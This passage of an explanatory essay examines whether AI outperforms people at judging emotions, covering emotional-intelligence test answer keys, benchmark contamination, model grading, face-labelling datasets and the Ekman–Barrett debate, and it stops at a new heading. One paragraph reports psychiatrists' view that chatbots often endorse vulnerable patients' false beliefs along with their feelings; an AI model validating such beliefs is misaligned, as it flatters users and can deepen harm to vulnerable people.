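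MacCann (2006), in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, argued that scoring by group judgement, or consensus scoring, could distort how tests relate to each other and to intelligence. She therefore used other kinds of answer key to develop two of the five tests in Schlegel's study, those with the questions about Alfonso's supervisor and Surbhi's new job. *What are the Optimum Test Development Decisions for Making Situational Judgment Tests*, a later paper by MacCann, supported the criticism of consensus scoring. It compared five ways of scoring the same answers from 546 online workers, using an index where 1 means the answers fit a single underlying trait perfectly. Consensus scoring reached 0.68, and the other methods reached between 0.85 and 0.97. That test was about dependability at work, so the result may not apply to tests of emotion.

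The new keys have weaknesses too. The one for Alfonso's test follows an appraisal theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman, in which people feel relief when something unpleasant stops. A test-taker who says that Alfonso feels joy gets no credit, although many people would feel joy when a horrible boss leaves. As Austin puts it, the answers are right within one model of emotion, and nobody can verify them objectively. Gandhi's group compared its own theory-based answers with people's answers, and dropped the theory-based ones because the two matched so poorly.

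For Surbhi's test, a dozen experts, including emotion researchers, therapists and life coaches, chose the most effective response to each situation. A panel that small could have its own biases. Reassuringly, MacCann found that women scored higher than men on the test whether the answer key came from the male experts or the female ones.

Neither test has high internal consistency, which measures how far people who do well on some questions also do well on the rest. Researchers usually hope for at least 0.7, but Austin found 0.67 for the test about managing emotions and only 0.48 for the one about understanding them. In *Validity evidence for the situational judgment test paradigm in emotional intelligence measurement*, Libbrecht and Lievens (2012) consider internal consistency the wrong standard for tests whose questions cover such different situations. They gave both tests to 32 students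 twice, two weeks apart, and the students' first and second scores correlated at 0.85 on one test and 0.72 on the other. The scores therefore seem to reflect something stable.

Much of what the emotional intelligence tests measure may be general verbal knowledge. In one of MacCann's studies, of 181 psychology students, the ability behind these tests correlated at 0.73 with the ability behind tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, so the two share about half their variation. Austin found a weaker connection, and only for the test about understanding emotions. If MacCann's figure is roughly right, high scores from language models shouldn't be surprising, because verbal knowledge is what they have most of. A person who scores high probably also has other relevant experience, such as years of dealing with upset friends, but there is no reason to assume the same of a model.

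### The people in the comparison

The human averages in Schlegel's study came mostly from earlier research, and the average for the test about managing emotions may understate how well people did. The original participants averaged 52% on that test, while the models averaged 78%. In one of the original scoring systems that MacCann describes, the score for each response was the proportion of experts who had chosen it. If eight of 12 experts chose the best response, a participant who chose it would earn 0.67 instead of a full point, so even someone who chose the best response every time would score well below 100%.

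If the 52% came from that system, it isn't a share of correct answers and shouldn't be compared with the models' 78%. This would help explain why Schlegel's new participants scored 69% on a short version of the same test. But it's only a possibility, since Schlegel and colleagues describe the test as marked right or wrong. The short version may also be easier.

The models' lead on the test about understanding emotions depends on which people they are compared with. The models in Schlegel's study averaged 78%, 18 points above the original participants, 200 Australian undergraduates who averaged 60%. Libbrecht and Lievens gave a Dutch translation of the test to Flemish medical students, and the 764 who completed everything averaged 27.7 out of 42, or 66%. Compared with them, the models lead by 12 points.

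Even so, the models' average score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the medical students' average. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, roughly one student in 15 did as well as the average model. These students had passed a competitive admission exam, which makes them a stronger comparison group than the general public. The claim that models outscore most people on this test still holds when the students are the baseline, but some people can match the models.

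### Questions the models may have seen before

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text may include the tests, a problem researchers call contamination. Both of MacCann's tests were available long before ChatGPT existed. Austin wrote in 2010 that researchers could get the questions and scoring keys for free, and some papers print sample questions with the answers. For example, Libbrecht and Lievens print a question in which Jill has great weather for her picnic, and they mark "joy" as correct.

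The models' lead was just as large on the copyrighted test, which is evidence that memorization doesn't fully explain it. But copyright only keeps the questions out of journal articles, and they may still be online.

A model could also have learned the theory behind an answer key without seeing any of the test questions. Roseman's appraisal theory appears in academic books and articles, as does the theory of conflict management that supplies the answers to another of Schlegel's tests. A model that had learned both theories would do well on new questions based on them. Learning them is as legitimate for a model as for a psychology student, but the model's scores would show that it knows what these psychologists think, and their theories could be wrong about people.

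The obvious remedy is to use new questions, and the models also did well on Gandhi's new stories and on the unpublished ratings in the Finnish study of film clips. But Gandhi's materials are now online, so a high score on them from a model trained this year would be weaker evidence than the original results were.

New questions don't resolve the doubts about the answer key either. When ChatGPT wrote its own versions of Schlegel's tests, it also decided which answers counted as correct, so its success at inventing situations doesn't show that it judged them correctly.

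### How photographs of faces get their labels

Programs that read faces learn from photographs that somebody has labelled with an emotion. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces this practice to Paul Ekman's experiments. For a study published in 1969, Ekman and colleagues went through 3,000 posed photographs and picked those they thought showed one pure emotion. People in several countries, including Japan, Brazil and Papua New Guinea, then matched each picture to one of six words. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the emotion the researchers thought the photograph showed.

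Ekman's group later tried to link emotions to particular facial movements. According to Campolo, an early version of their coding scheme relied on the researchers' "own combined observations and intuitions", which they checked by looking in a mirror and at each other. Its replacement described muscle movements in more detail, but Ekman estimated in 1992 that coders needed about 100 hours of training and took an hour to code a minute of video.

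Computer scientists offered to speed this up, and Campolo argues that Ekman's experiments suited them unusually well. The experiments used photographs, a short list of words and one correct word per photograph, which is what a programmer needs to train a program to sort images. The program then learns to reproduce the labels, including any mistakes.

Modern datasets are far bigger, and many use pictures from the internet instead of posed ones. *EMONET-FACE*, by Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, compares several of them. AffectNet, one of the best known, has 450,000 images and eight emotions, while EMOTIC has about 18,000 images and 26 emotions. According to the paper, neither has labels from experts. Labelers can't ask a stranger in an internet picture what she was feeling, so they can only record how she looked to them.

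Schuhmann's group wanted better labels, so they recruited 13 people with psychology degrees. They also replaced the photographs with computer-generated faces. In a typical instruction, they asked the image generator for a realistic close-up of a 70-year-old Hispanic woman who seems to feel triumph. Generating the faces gave the researchers clear pictures and a good balance of ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and it avoided the privacy problems of using real people. But because nobody in the pictures felt anything, a program's score on EmoNet-Face can only measure agreement about how a face looks, not how well the program detects felt emotion.

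The experts didn't agree much. Four of them rated each of 2,500 faces from 0 to 7 on 40 emotions. The average agreement between two experts was 0.20, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. A similar measure that covers all the raters at once gave 0.19, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The average hides big differences between emotions:

| Emotion | Agreement among experts |
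|---|---|
| Elation | 0.58 |
| Amusement | 0.56 |
| Anger | 0.46 |
| Contemplation | −0.02 |
| Concentration | −0.02 |
| Interest | −0.08 |

The experts' task was hard because many of the 40 categories are similar, such as shame and embarrassment. Schuhmann and colleagues think the disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the faces more than careless rating. The pattern supports this view, since the same experts agreed reasonably well about elation and not at all about interest. The researchers suggest that programs should predict the range of plausible answers instead of one correct label.

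The paper's main claim is that the group's own program performs as well as human experts. The program agreed with a typical expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with no statistically significant difference. But agreement among the experts was only 0.20. Matching that is a fair achievement for a program, but it is far from reading faces accurately. The paper also mentions "super-human" consistency in some cases, which is a claim only about consistency.

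One way to get higher agreement is to keep only the faces that people agree about. For a second set of images, Schuhmann's group started with 19,999 faces, each meant to show a certain emotion. A first annotator confirmed the emotion in 14,670 of them, a second confirmed it in 11,018 of those, and a third check removed more. This is a sensible way to collect clear examples for training, but a test made only of such faces would be easier than real life, where observers disagree about some faces.

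The researchers also tried their program on real photographs from AffectNet, where it matched the existing labels 76% of the time overall, but 99% of the time for happy faces, 41% for disgusted ones and 29% for contemptuous ones. The scoring may have been generous, because the program could count several emotions in the same face. AffectNet's labels are other people's impressions, so this test also compares the program with observers.

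### When another model marks the answers

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers now use labels generated by a model. Schuhmann's group trained its program on 203,201 faces labelled by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before fine-tuning it on the experts' labels. Some benchmarks also use a model to grade answers, especially when the task is to write a comforting reply, which can't be checked against a list of options.

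If the marking model is wrong about 20% of the questions, a second model that makes exactly the same mistakes will score 100%, and a person who answers every question correctly will score 80%. The second model would rank above the person even though the person was more accurate.

Models seem to share many of their mistakes, though not all. Across 105 questions, the six models in Schlegel's study tended to get the same ones right and wrong, with an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They may have learned from similar text, or the questions may be hard in the same way for all of them. Either way, their six high scores aren't independent pieces of evidence, and any one of these models would be a poor choice to mark the others.

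When people and a marking model disagree, the scores alone can't show which is wrong. The same problem arose with the blended emotions test that ChatGPT wrote, where people rarely chose some of the answers ChatGPT had marked as correct.

Researchers can reduce the problem by having people score a sample of the same replies and checking that the grading model's scores match theirs. If they do, the model is a cheap substitute for human raters. But the benchmark then measures agreement with those raters, so the original criticism applies to it too.

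### What can be said for consensus

Defenders of these tests can fairly reply that knowing what most people would think is a large part of understanding people. A manager announcing job cuts to 1,000 employees needs to know how the typical employee will take the news. For that purpose, the most common answer is the right one. The same is true for designing an animated character, a use Schuhmann's group also had in mind.

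The popular answer is also often the best available guess about an individual. In the example with Amy, the program that always gave the popular answer was right for 64% of individuals, while a second person was right for only 45%. Someone trying to tell how a stranger felt from only a written description would do better to use the program.

The test keys also aren't arbitrary, since scores have some connection with how people's lives go, though the evidence is mixed. MacCann found that among 149 volunteers in Sydney, those who did better on the test about managing emotions had less anxiety, depression and stress. But in the study of 181 students, scores on the same test had no relationship with stress, loneliness or satisfaction with life.

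The criticism also applies less to the Finnish study of film clips, because its answer key came from viewers' reports of their own feelings rather than outsiders' guesses. The limit on how accurately any one viewer's feelings can be predicted still applies.

The critics are right that most of these results are too weak to show that AI is better than people at judging emotions. They do support the claim that AI is better than one person at giving the typical answer, which is a useful skill.

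### From tests to conversations

People care about these scores mostly because they hope, or fear, that a model that does well on a test will also handle real people well. Even among humans, the connection is weak. MacCann reports that scores on emotional intelligence tests correlate at 0.17 with performance at work, across ten samples totaling 887 people, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in performance. For medical students, the correlation with grades in interpersonal skills was 0.23.

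Part of the reason is that knowing the best response is different from giving it. In a study MacCann describes, 156 psychology students took a version of the test about managing emotions. Their scores were more closely related to intelligence and school achievement when the questions asked what they *should* do, and to personality and well-being when the same questions asked what they *would* do. Austin similarly argues that test-takers have to solve the problems on an intelligence test, but when asked about a crying colleague, they only have to give an opinion about what to do, not calm the colleague down.

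More realistic tests may predict behaviour better. When a Belgian medical school used a video test in its admissions, the scores correlated at 0.34 with later grades in interpersonal skills, compared with 0.09 for a written version. The written version was adapted from the video, which may have made it worse than one written from scratch. In MacCann's own study of 427 American students, video and text tests gave similar results, except that video scores were more closely related to the ability to recognise emotions.

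GPT-5 recognizes emotions well but replies poorly, which suggests that a good conversation needs more than knowledge. The consistency that Schlegel and colleagues count as an advantage of models therefore may not settle the matter.

Some clinicians are much harsher. In *How Can We Make Supersmart Chatbots More Emotionally Intelligent?* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the psychiatry professors Frances and Ruffalo accept that chatbots outscore people on the tests, but say the chatbots are often inept with real people, especially vulnerable ones. Their main complaint is that chatbots often validate a patient's beliefs as well as his feelings. If a patient is frightened because he believes his neighbours are spying on him, a good therapist acknowledges the fear and gently questions the belief, but a chatbot, they say, will often endorse both. The harm can build up over weeks of conversation, and separate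 multiple-choice questions would not detect it.

Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens. But even a small failure rate could affect many people. Gandhi's group cite figures from Anthropic suggesting that about 3% of conversations with Claude are about emotional matters, and estimate that chatbots may have millions of such conversations a day.

Frances and Ruffalo propose a better test. Chatbots and human clinicians would both talk to stand-ins for patients, and experienced psychotherapists would rate the conversations without knowing which ones involved a chatbot. A chatbot would pass only if it did at least as well as the clinicians, particularly at recognising when not to agree with a patient. Frances and Ruffalo expect today's chatbots to fail badly. Because the therapists' ratings would decide the result, the test would still measure agreement with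 experts, but about how a whole conversation went instead of which of four options sounds best.

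## Whether faces show what people feel

A program that learns from observers' impressions of faces could still detect felt emotion well if the observers are usually right. If nearly everyone who looks disappointed is disappointed, it hardly matters that nobody asked Amy how she felt when she opened the letter. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether faces are that informative.

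Most of the argument today is between two theories. According to basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman did the most to establish, some emotions, such as anger and fear, are evolved categories with characteristic expressions. According to constructed emotion theory, which Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, has done the most to develop, the brain builds each instance of an emotion from the situation and the person's past experience. On this theory, two angry people may have little in common, including what their faces do.

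### The case for universal expressions

Charles Darwin argued in the 19th century that people everywhere express emotions with much the same movements. Ekman's experiments with posed photographs seemed to confirm this, since people from very different cultures tended to choose the same word for the same face. Many researchers have since repeated the experiment. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) cites a 2002 meta-analysis in which people from Western countries chose the expected word or face about 85% of the time, compared with about 72% in countries less similar to the United States, such as Malaysia and Ethiopia. Guessing among six words would be right about 17% of the time.

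Supporters then argue that if people everywhere can recognise an angry face, people everywhere must make one, and that if everyone makes it, it is probably innate. Such expressions could have evolved because a face that warns a rival of an attack, or a friend of danger, helps both the person who makes it and the person who can read it.

According to the theory, each emotion has a prototypical expression, and real expressions vary around it (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*). The prototype for anger is furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips, but someone who also opens her mouth, or doesn't move her brows, can still look recognisably angry. When an angry person does something quite different, such as smile, supporters usually attribute this to a separate process that changes the natural expression. She may be hiding her anger from a customer,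 or following local customs about which feelings to show. Expressions may also differ between cultures, somewhat as dialects do. *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images* mentions evidence that people in Eastern cultures, unlike Westerners, represent the strength of an emotion with distinctive eye movements.

These explanations are plausible, since most people have smiled at somebody they were furious with. But they make the theory hard to refute, because researchers can explain away any exception by saying that the angry person was suppressing a scowl, even without separate evidence of it.

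### From six expressions to dozens

Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen, who worked together at the University of California, Berkeley, have updated the theory. They think people have far more than six expressions, and that these shade into one another. They have also moved from studying posed photographs to studying recordings of ordinary life.

Their largest study is Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, published in Nature. One neural network labelled the expressions in videos with terms such as "amusement" and "pain". A second network classified what was happening in three million videos from 144 countries. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, the second network distinguished 653 contexts, including weddings, weight lifting and fireworks. The researchers then checked which expressions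 went with which contexts in 12 regions of the world. In every region, the first network tended to label expressions "amusement" in videos of practical jokes and "pain" in videos of weight lifting.

The second network might have identified the context partly from people's faces, for example by labeling a room of smiling people as a wedding. The two networks' outputs would then match for a trivial reason. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second experiment on another three million videos, in which software identified the context from the words in the titles and descriptions.

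The main result is that the links between expressions and contexts were 70% preserved across the 12 regions. In a University of California news article by Yasmin Anwar, Keltner says this supports Darwin's view that people everywhere express emotion in their faces. The result does support the view that facial expressions vary with the situation in similar ways around the world, and no earlier study had shown this on a comparable scale.

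But the 70% describes how similar the regions are to each other, not how closely expressions and contexts go together. Suppose the software found an amused expression in 12% of practical-joke videos and 6% of all other videos in every region. The pattern would be identical across regions, yet the software would find no amused expression in 88% of the practical-joke videos.

The researchers also didn't ask anyone in the videos how they felt. A weight lifter who grimaces may be in pain or may only be straining. People at weddings smile partly because someone is filming them, and a guest who is unhappy may smile too.

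A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), came closer to measuring felt emotion. It used 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, together with reports of what they experienced. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 separate dimensions of the reported experience, many more than just valence and activation. This is probably the best evidence for Cowen and Keltner's position, because it suggests that faces reflect a richer set of feelings.

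As in the Finnish study of film clips, though, the predictions were about people's average experience, not any individual's. If a third of amused viewers and a tenth of unamused viewers smile at a clip, one viewer's smile is only a modest clue to whether she is amused. But if 30 out of 100 viewers smile at one clip and ten out of 100 smile at another, the first clip is almost certainly funnier. A company could therefore learn a lot from viewers' faces about which advertisement people enjoy, but very little about any one customer.

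*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined how people interpret faces. The researchers asked 5,833 people in six countries to imitate the expressions in 4,659 photographs, then rate each expression for 48 emotions and mental states in their own language. This produced 423,193 imitated faces, which let the researchers train a network on facial movements while ignoring who was making them and where. Using the network, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, which develops software to measure emotional expression, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. The study shows that faces convey much more to observers than six emotions, but the participants were copying photographs, so it can't show what the people in the photographs felt.

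### The case that the brain builds emotions

Constructed emotion theory starts from how the brain categorises things in general. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (2026), in its account of recent work by Barrett and the neuroscientist Earl Miller, gives an example of how the situation determines what the brain makes of a sound. People hear a sudden rhythmic patter as a pigeon taking off when they are on an open street on a clear day, but as a stranger's footsteps when they are in a dark alley at night.

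Barrett thinks emotions work in a similar way. The word "anger" covers many different kinds of episodes, and what a person does with her face depends on what would help at the time. If she needs to get past an obstacle, scowling might work in one situation, while laughing or staring calmly might work better in another. On this view, when an angry person laughs, she may be expressing her anger rather than covering up a scowl.

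The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues is the fullest statement of the evidence on this side. The five researchers, who included psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists, concentrated on the six emotions that Ekman made famous. They used three tests to examine both how people move their faces when they have an emotion and what observers infer from those movements.

The first is consistency (the review calls it reliability), or how often people who feel an emotion make a given expression. If angry people rarely scowl, a program that looks for scowls will miss most angry people. The second is specificity, or how far an expression is confined to one emotion. If people also scowl when concentrating, the program will mistake some concentration for anger. The third is whether the findings hold in other cultures and situations. A program that works on American students in a laboratory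 may fail on Kenyan nurses at work.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the evidence fell short on all three. People do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than expected by chance. But how they express each emotion varies a great deal between cultures, between situations and even between people in the same situation. The same facial movements can also express different emotions, or none.

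This matters outside psychology because many people already act as if faces were reliable signs of emotion. According to the review, American agencies trained FBI and airport security staff to look for particular expressions when trying to spot terrorists. In 2018, Microsoft was offering software that reported anger, contempt and other emotions from video, and described the expressions as universal on its website.

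### Was Ekman's method too easy?

Barrett also thinks Ekman's experiments gave participants more help than their designers realised. Participants usually chose from a short list, so someone who saw a scowl had to pick one of Ekman's six emotions and couldn't answer that the scowling person was confused or had indigestion. In the 2002 meta-analysis, 95% of the studies asked people to choose from a list like this.

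People's answers vary much more when researchers remove the list of emotion words. In a 2014 study, Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba people in Namibia, who had little exposure to Western culture, to sort photographs of faces without giving them emotion words. The Himba sorted the faces into different groups than Americans did. Barrett counts 11 articles since 2008 that used less restrictive methods in small-scale societies and found considerable variation. When participants are allowed to, they often choose labels that aren't emotions, and may say that a scowling man is hungry or wants to be left alone.

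The photographs are unusual too, because most show people posing exaggerated expressions without any context. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* reports a finding that suggests children don't learn about emotions mainly from faces like these. Real faces can also mislead when cropped. Barrett uses a photograph of a woman with her eyes squeezed shut and her mouth wide open, who seems to be screaming in terror. The full picture shows the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

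This criticism weakens Ekman's evidence but doesn't invalidate it. A list of six words can push people towards agreement, but if the photographs carried no information, people in Ethiopia and the United States would have no particular reason to choose the same word for the same face. Some of the agreement may come from elimination, as participants learn over repeated trials which words they haven't used, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 17% and 72%.

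The Williams photograph has the same limitation. Barrett chose it because it is so striking, and it shows only that one face can badly mislead, which few people on either side deny. To learn how often faces mislead, researchers need a large set of faces that nobody picked to make the point.

### The actors study

Barrett and colleagues tried to provide one in a 2021 Nature Communications study, described in Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*. They used photographs of famous actors from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor a detailed scenario to perform, such as a biker coming out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley. The scenarios contained no emotion words. This mattered because an actor asked to look "sad" will probably produce the frown people associate with the word.

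The researchers used 604 of the 731 photographs, leaving out those in which a hand or a tilted head hid too much of the face. Three trained coders recorded which facial muscles each actor had moved. 839 volunteers read the scenarios without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each one would evoke 13 emotions, including anger, awe, embarrassment and pride. The researchers used the median ratings to assign each scenario to an emotion.

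The actors portrayed the same emotion with many different facial expressions and used similar expressions for different emotions. If basic emotion theory were right in its simplest form, the actors in angry scenarios would mostly have scowled and the others mostly would not have.

The researchers then tested whether the face or the scenario mattered more to observers. One group of 842 people rated the faces alone, and another group of 845 rated each face together with its scenario. The two sets of ratings often differed, though they should have been similar if the meaning came mostly from the face. The meaning people saw in a face came mainly from the scenario.

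It's a good design, and the actors had no reason to help either theory. Still, several features of the study may have made faces look less informative than they are. Acting an emotion is different from feeling it, even if professionals are unusually good at making it believable. Schatz was making books of portraits, so he may have preferred striking pictures to typical ones. Assigning each scenario a single emotion also hides mixtures. A biker who sees his Harley crushed might be angry, shocked and contemptuous at once, and if an actor played up the contempt, the actor's face would count as evidence that angry faces vary.

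The comparison between faces and stories depends on how clearly each story implies an emotion. The Harley scenario leaves little doubt about how the biker feels, so a photograph can't add much. If the story had been "a man reads a text message", people would have had to rely on his face. The study shows that a detailed story usually outweighs a still photograph, which matters for AI systems that see only the photograph. It doesn't show that faces are useless when nothing else is available.

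### What a scowl is worth

In Western studies, people scowl in about 35% of angry episodes. The rest of the time they do something else, such as bang a fist on the table. The 35% figure comes from a new paper by Barrett and colleagues, as reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) in *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* ("From the Mona Lisa's smile to court verdicts").

To work out how likely a scowling person is to be angry, we also need to know how common anger is and how often people scowl when they aren't angry. Suppose that 10% of all episodes involve anger and that people scowl in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 episodes, 100 involve anger, and 35 of those include a scowl. The other 900 include 90 scowls. That makes 125 scowls, of which 35, or 28%, come from angry people.

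A scowl raises the probability of anger from 10% to 28%, which is why researchers keep finding results above chance. But an observer who concludes that a scowling person is angry will be wrong 72% of the time, and she will miss 65 of the 100 angry episodes because the person doesn't scowl in them.

A program that labels every scowl "angry" and everything else "not angry" would be right in 845 of the 1,000 cases, or 84.5%. A program that never used the label "angry" would be right 90% of the time. Better cameras wouldn't help, since the calculation already assumes that the program detects every scowl. As Barrett told Northeastern Global News, companies that claim to detect anger can probably detect scowling, under good conditions.

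Context greatly changes the result. The table below gives figures for the biker and for a diner squinting at a menu without her reading glasses. These figures are also made up, but they should seem reasonable.

| Situation | Anger before seeing the face | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Anger given a scowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 10% | 35% | 10% | 28% |
| A Porsche has just hit his motorcycle | 60% | 35% | 10% | 84% |
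| She is reading a menu without her glasses | 1% | 35% | 50% | 0.7% |

The same scowl can mean that anger is very likely or extremely unlikely. Even when the biker isn't scowling, the chance that he is angry is 52%, which is higher than the chance for a random stranger who is scowling.

Context also works differently in the biker and diner examples. It only changes how likely the biker was to be angry to begin with, and a scowl is still evidence of anger. For the diner, it changes what a scowl means. People without their glasses scowl at menus whether they are angry or not, so a scowl here makes anger slightly less likely than it was before the scowl. Basic emotion theorists can accept both cases, but they tend to treat the diner as an exception. Barrett thinks the diner's case is normal, and that no facial movement has a fixed emotional meaning for context to adjust.

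More cues also help. Suppose people raise their voices in 40% of angry episodes and 10% of others, and that scowling and raising their voices are unrelated once we know whether they are angry. If we know nothing else, a scowl and a raised voice together make anger 61% likely, up from 28% for a scowl alone, but that is still a poor basis for accusing anyone.

Courts sometimes accept much weaker reasoning. InternetUA describes the case of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas court sentenced to death in 2008 after the death of her two-year-old daughter. A Texas Ranger testified that her bowed head and averted eyes meant she was guilty. Even if most guilty people behaved that way, many mothers who had just lost a child would too. Barrett and colleagues' conclusions about faces helped stop the execution in 2022, but an appeals court refused this year to overturn the verdict.

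### Why machine learning hasn't settled the argument

Some scientists hoped to use AI to find out which theory was right, because a computer can examine millions of faces without favouring any theory. Early results were not encouraging. In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026).

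In a 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues argue that the better systems built since then still haven't settled whether faces show what people feel. They reviewed machine-learning studies by researchers on both sides of the debate and, according to InternetUA, concluded that the models reproduced the assumptions and examples the researchers had given them.

The choice of labels is one way this can happen, because a network can only assign the labels it has. If it has a label for anger but none for concentration, it will label concentrating chess players as angry in every country, and the result will look universal. In his history of face-labelling, Campolo makes a related argument that machine learning changes the categories it takes from psychology, partly by treating visible expressions as indicators of some deeper signal.

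The choice of method also matters, because two programs can work correctly on the same data and lead researchers to opposite conclusions. Suppose 100 angry people make ten different faces between them. A researcher who believes in basic emotions might train a program to tell faces labelled "angry" from faces labelled "sad". The program may succeed by learning all ten angry faces, and she will report that anger has a recognisable expression. A researcher who believes in constructed emotions might have another program group the same faces by similarity, without labels. It will find ten groups, none of which corresponds to anger as a whole, and he will report that anger has no characteristic expression.

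Brain research has produced a disagreement of this sort. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, reanalysed a study that had linked individual patterns of brain activity to 34 categories of emotion, using ratings averaged over a group. When they made as few assumptions as possible about how the data would vary, the original links disappeared and they found large differences between individuals instead. Barrett was one of the researchers, and her theory predicts large differences, so a sceptic could say that this team also found what it was looking for. Westlin and colleagues sensibly conclude that nobody should take a hypothesis seriously until several methods of analysis support it.

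Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions or categories emotion has. Some use two dimensions and others more than 20 categories, partly because their methods differ (Lin, Han and colleagues, *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, 2025). Cowen's figures of 12 dimensions of experience and 28 of facial meaning are probably best read as evidence that the number is larger than two or six. Different photographs or words might well produce another number.

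However, the argument in the 2026 paper can be taken too far. The Nature study's designers chose the labels, but that choice didn't determine the result. The network's labels showed a common pattern across regions, which wouldn't have happened if expressions had nothing to do with situations, or if the connection were completely different in each region. The choice of labels does affect what we should call the pattern, and the network's output can't show whether "pain" is the right word for a weight lifter's face.

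Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the same varied data under different theories, and including voice, words and context as well as faces. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* (2025) describes a similar study of bodily signals. Twelve groups of researchers analysed the same recordings of 30 volunteers watching videos chosen to make them afraid, bored, relaxed or amused. The organisers varied how the groups trained and tested their models, to see whether differences in method might explain why researchers disagree about emotion. A version for faces, with both camps agreeing on the tests in advance, would be more useful than another large study by either camp alone.

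### What still divides the two sides

The two sides are closer on the facts than their rhetoric suggests. Barrett accepts that people make the expected faces more often than chance. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro wrote in 2017 that no set of facial movements or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the link between situations and expressions as stronger than zero and weaker than perfect. A link of that strength rules out the extreme version of each position, which few researchers hold.

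Basic emotion theorists and Barrett disagree about why angry faces vary. Basic emotion theorists think anger has a natural expression, and that real faces differ from it because people hide their feelings, follow customs or feel several things at once. Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that anger has no natural expression. One way to test these views would be to film people who are angry and alone, with no reason to hide it. Basic emotion theory would gain support if their faces were much more alike than angry faces usually are, while constructed emotion theory would gain support if their faces still depended on what each person was trying to do.

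The dispute has lasted partly because neither side has said how much variation would prove it wrong. Barrett asks how many meanings one face can have before basic emotion theory fails, and researchers haven't agreed on a number. Without one, the finding that people scowl in 35% of angry episodes can count for the theory, because the rate is well above chance, or against it, because people didn't scowl in most of the episodes.

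Some researchers think both theories could be right about different things. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2023) proposed that basic emotion theory explains the body's regulatory states and constructed emotion theory explains feelings. The LessWrong post has a comparable idea, with innate reactions in the brainstem and hypothalamus, and learned concepts of emotion in the cortex. Barrett and 15 colleagues did not accept the compromise. In their reply, *The Theory of Constructed Emotion: More Than a Feeling* (Barrett, Atzil and colleagues, 2025), they want constructed emotion theory to explain the whole emotion, including what the body does.

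### Which AI systems this affects

The dispute matters most for systems that analyze only a face or only a voice. Companies already use them to monitor children during lessons, assess job applicants and look for suspicious airline passengers, and European law now bans some of these uses. These systems are in the same position as the observer in the first row of the table. They can do better than chance and might be useful for studying large groups, but neither theory gives good grounds for using them to tell an individual what she feels. Keltner and Cordaro's concession also covers vocal cues, so adding sound gives a system more evidence but not a direct measure of the feeling.

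Machines might still read faces better than people do, since people aren't very good at it. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) asked ten psychology students to sort videos of people's faces into five categories, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The students were right about 44% of the time for both disgust and neutral faces and 33% for amusement, but they did no better than chance on fear and sexual desire. A computer program did about as well as the students on the first three and beat chance on the other two. With only ten judges, all from the same laboratory, the study can't establish how people in general would do. But it suggests that a face may contain information human observers miss, and that a program could be superhuman at this task while still being wrong most of the time.

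Language models that read a story have much better evidence than systems given only a face, because they get the context. Both camps agree that context is informative, and it outweighed the face in the actors study. Amy's story states what she wanted and what the colleges decided, so a model hardly needs to see her. The weakness of faces as evidence of feeling is therefore a strong objection to emotion recognition from photographs, but it mostly doesn't apply to the claim that language models reason well about described situations.

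Newer models can take pictures, sound and text together. It makes sense for them to start with the situation and then use the face to adjust the answer, as in the table. It would be a mistake to let a confident label such as "angry" override a good explanation for the scowl.

Constructed emotion theory raises one difficulty for models that predict emotions from stories. If the brain builds emotions partly from a person's past, even a complete account of the present situation leaves out some of what determines how they feel. For example, two applicants may want to attend the same college and receive the same rejection letter. One may be devastated, while the other shrugs because she has already had four rejections that month and stopped hoping.

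## How well AI predicts the emotions people report themselves

If two applicants get the same rejection letter and only one is devastated, the simplest way to find out which one is to ask them. Researchers can then give a model and a human stranger the same evidence, such as something each applicant wrote, and see whose guesses are closer to the applicants' answers.

If models have only learned how raters label emotions, they should lose much of their lead over human strangers when the correct answers come from people's own reports. If they keep that lead, they are better than a stranger at guessing what someone will report, though perhaps only because they make fewer odd choices. Pooling several people's answers also reduces odd choices, so it matters whether a model can beat a group.

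### Social media posts

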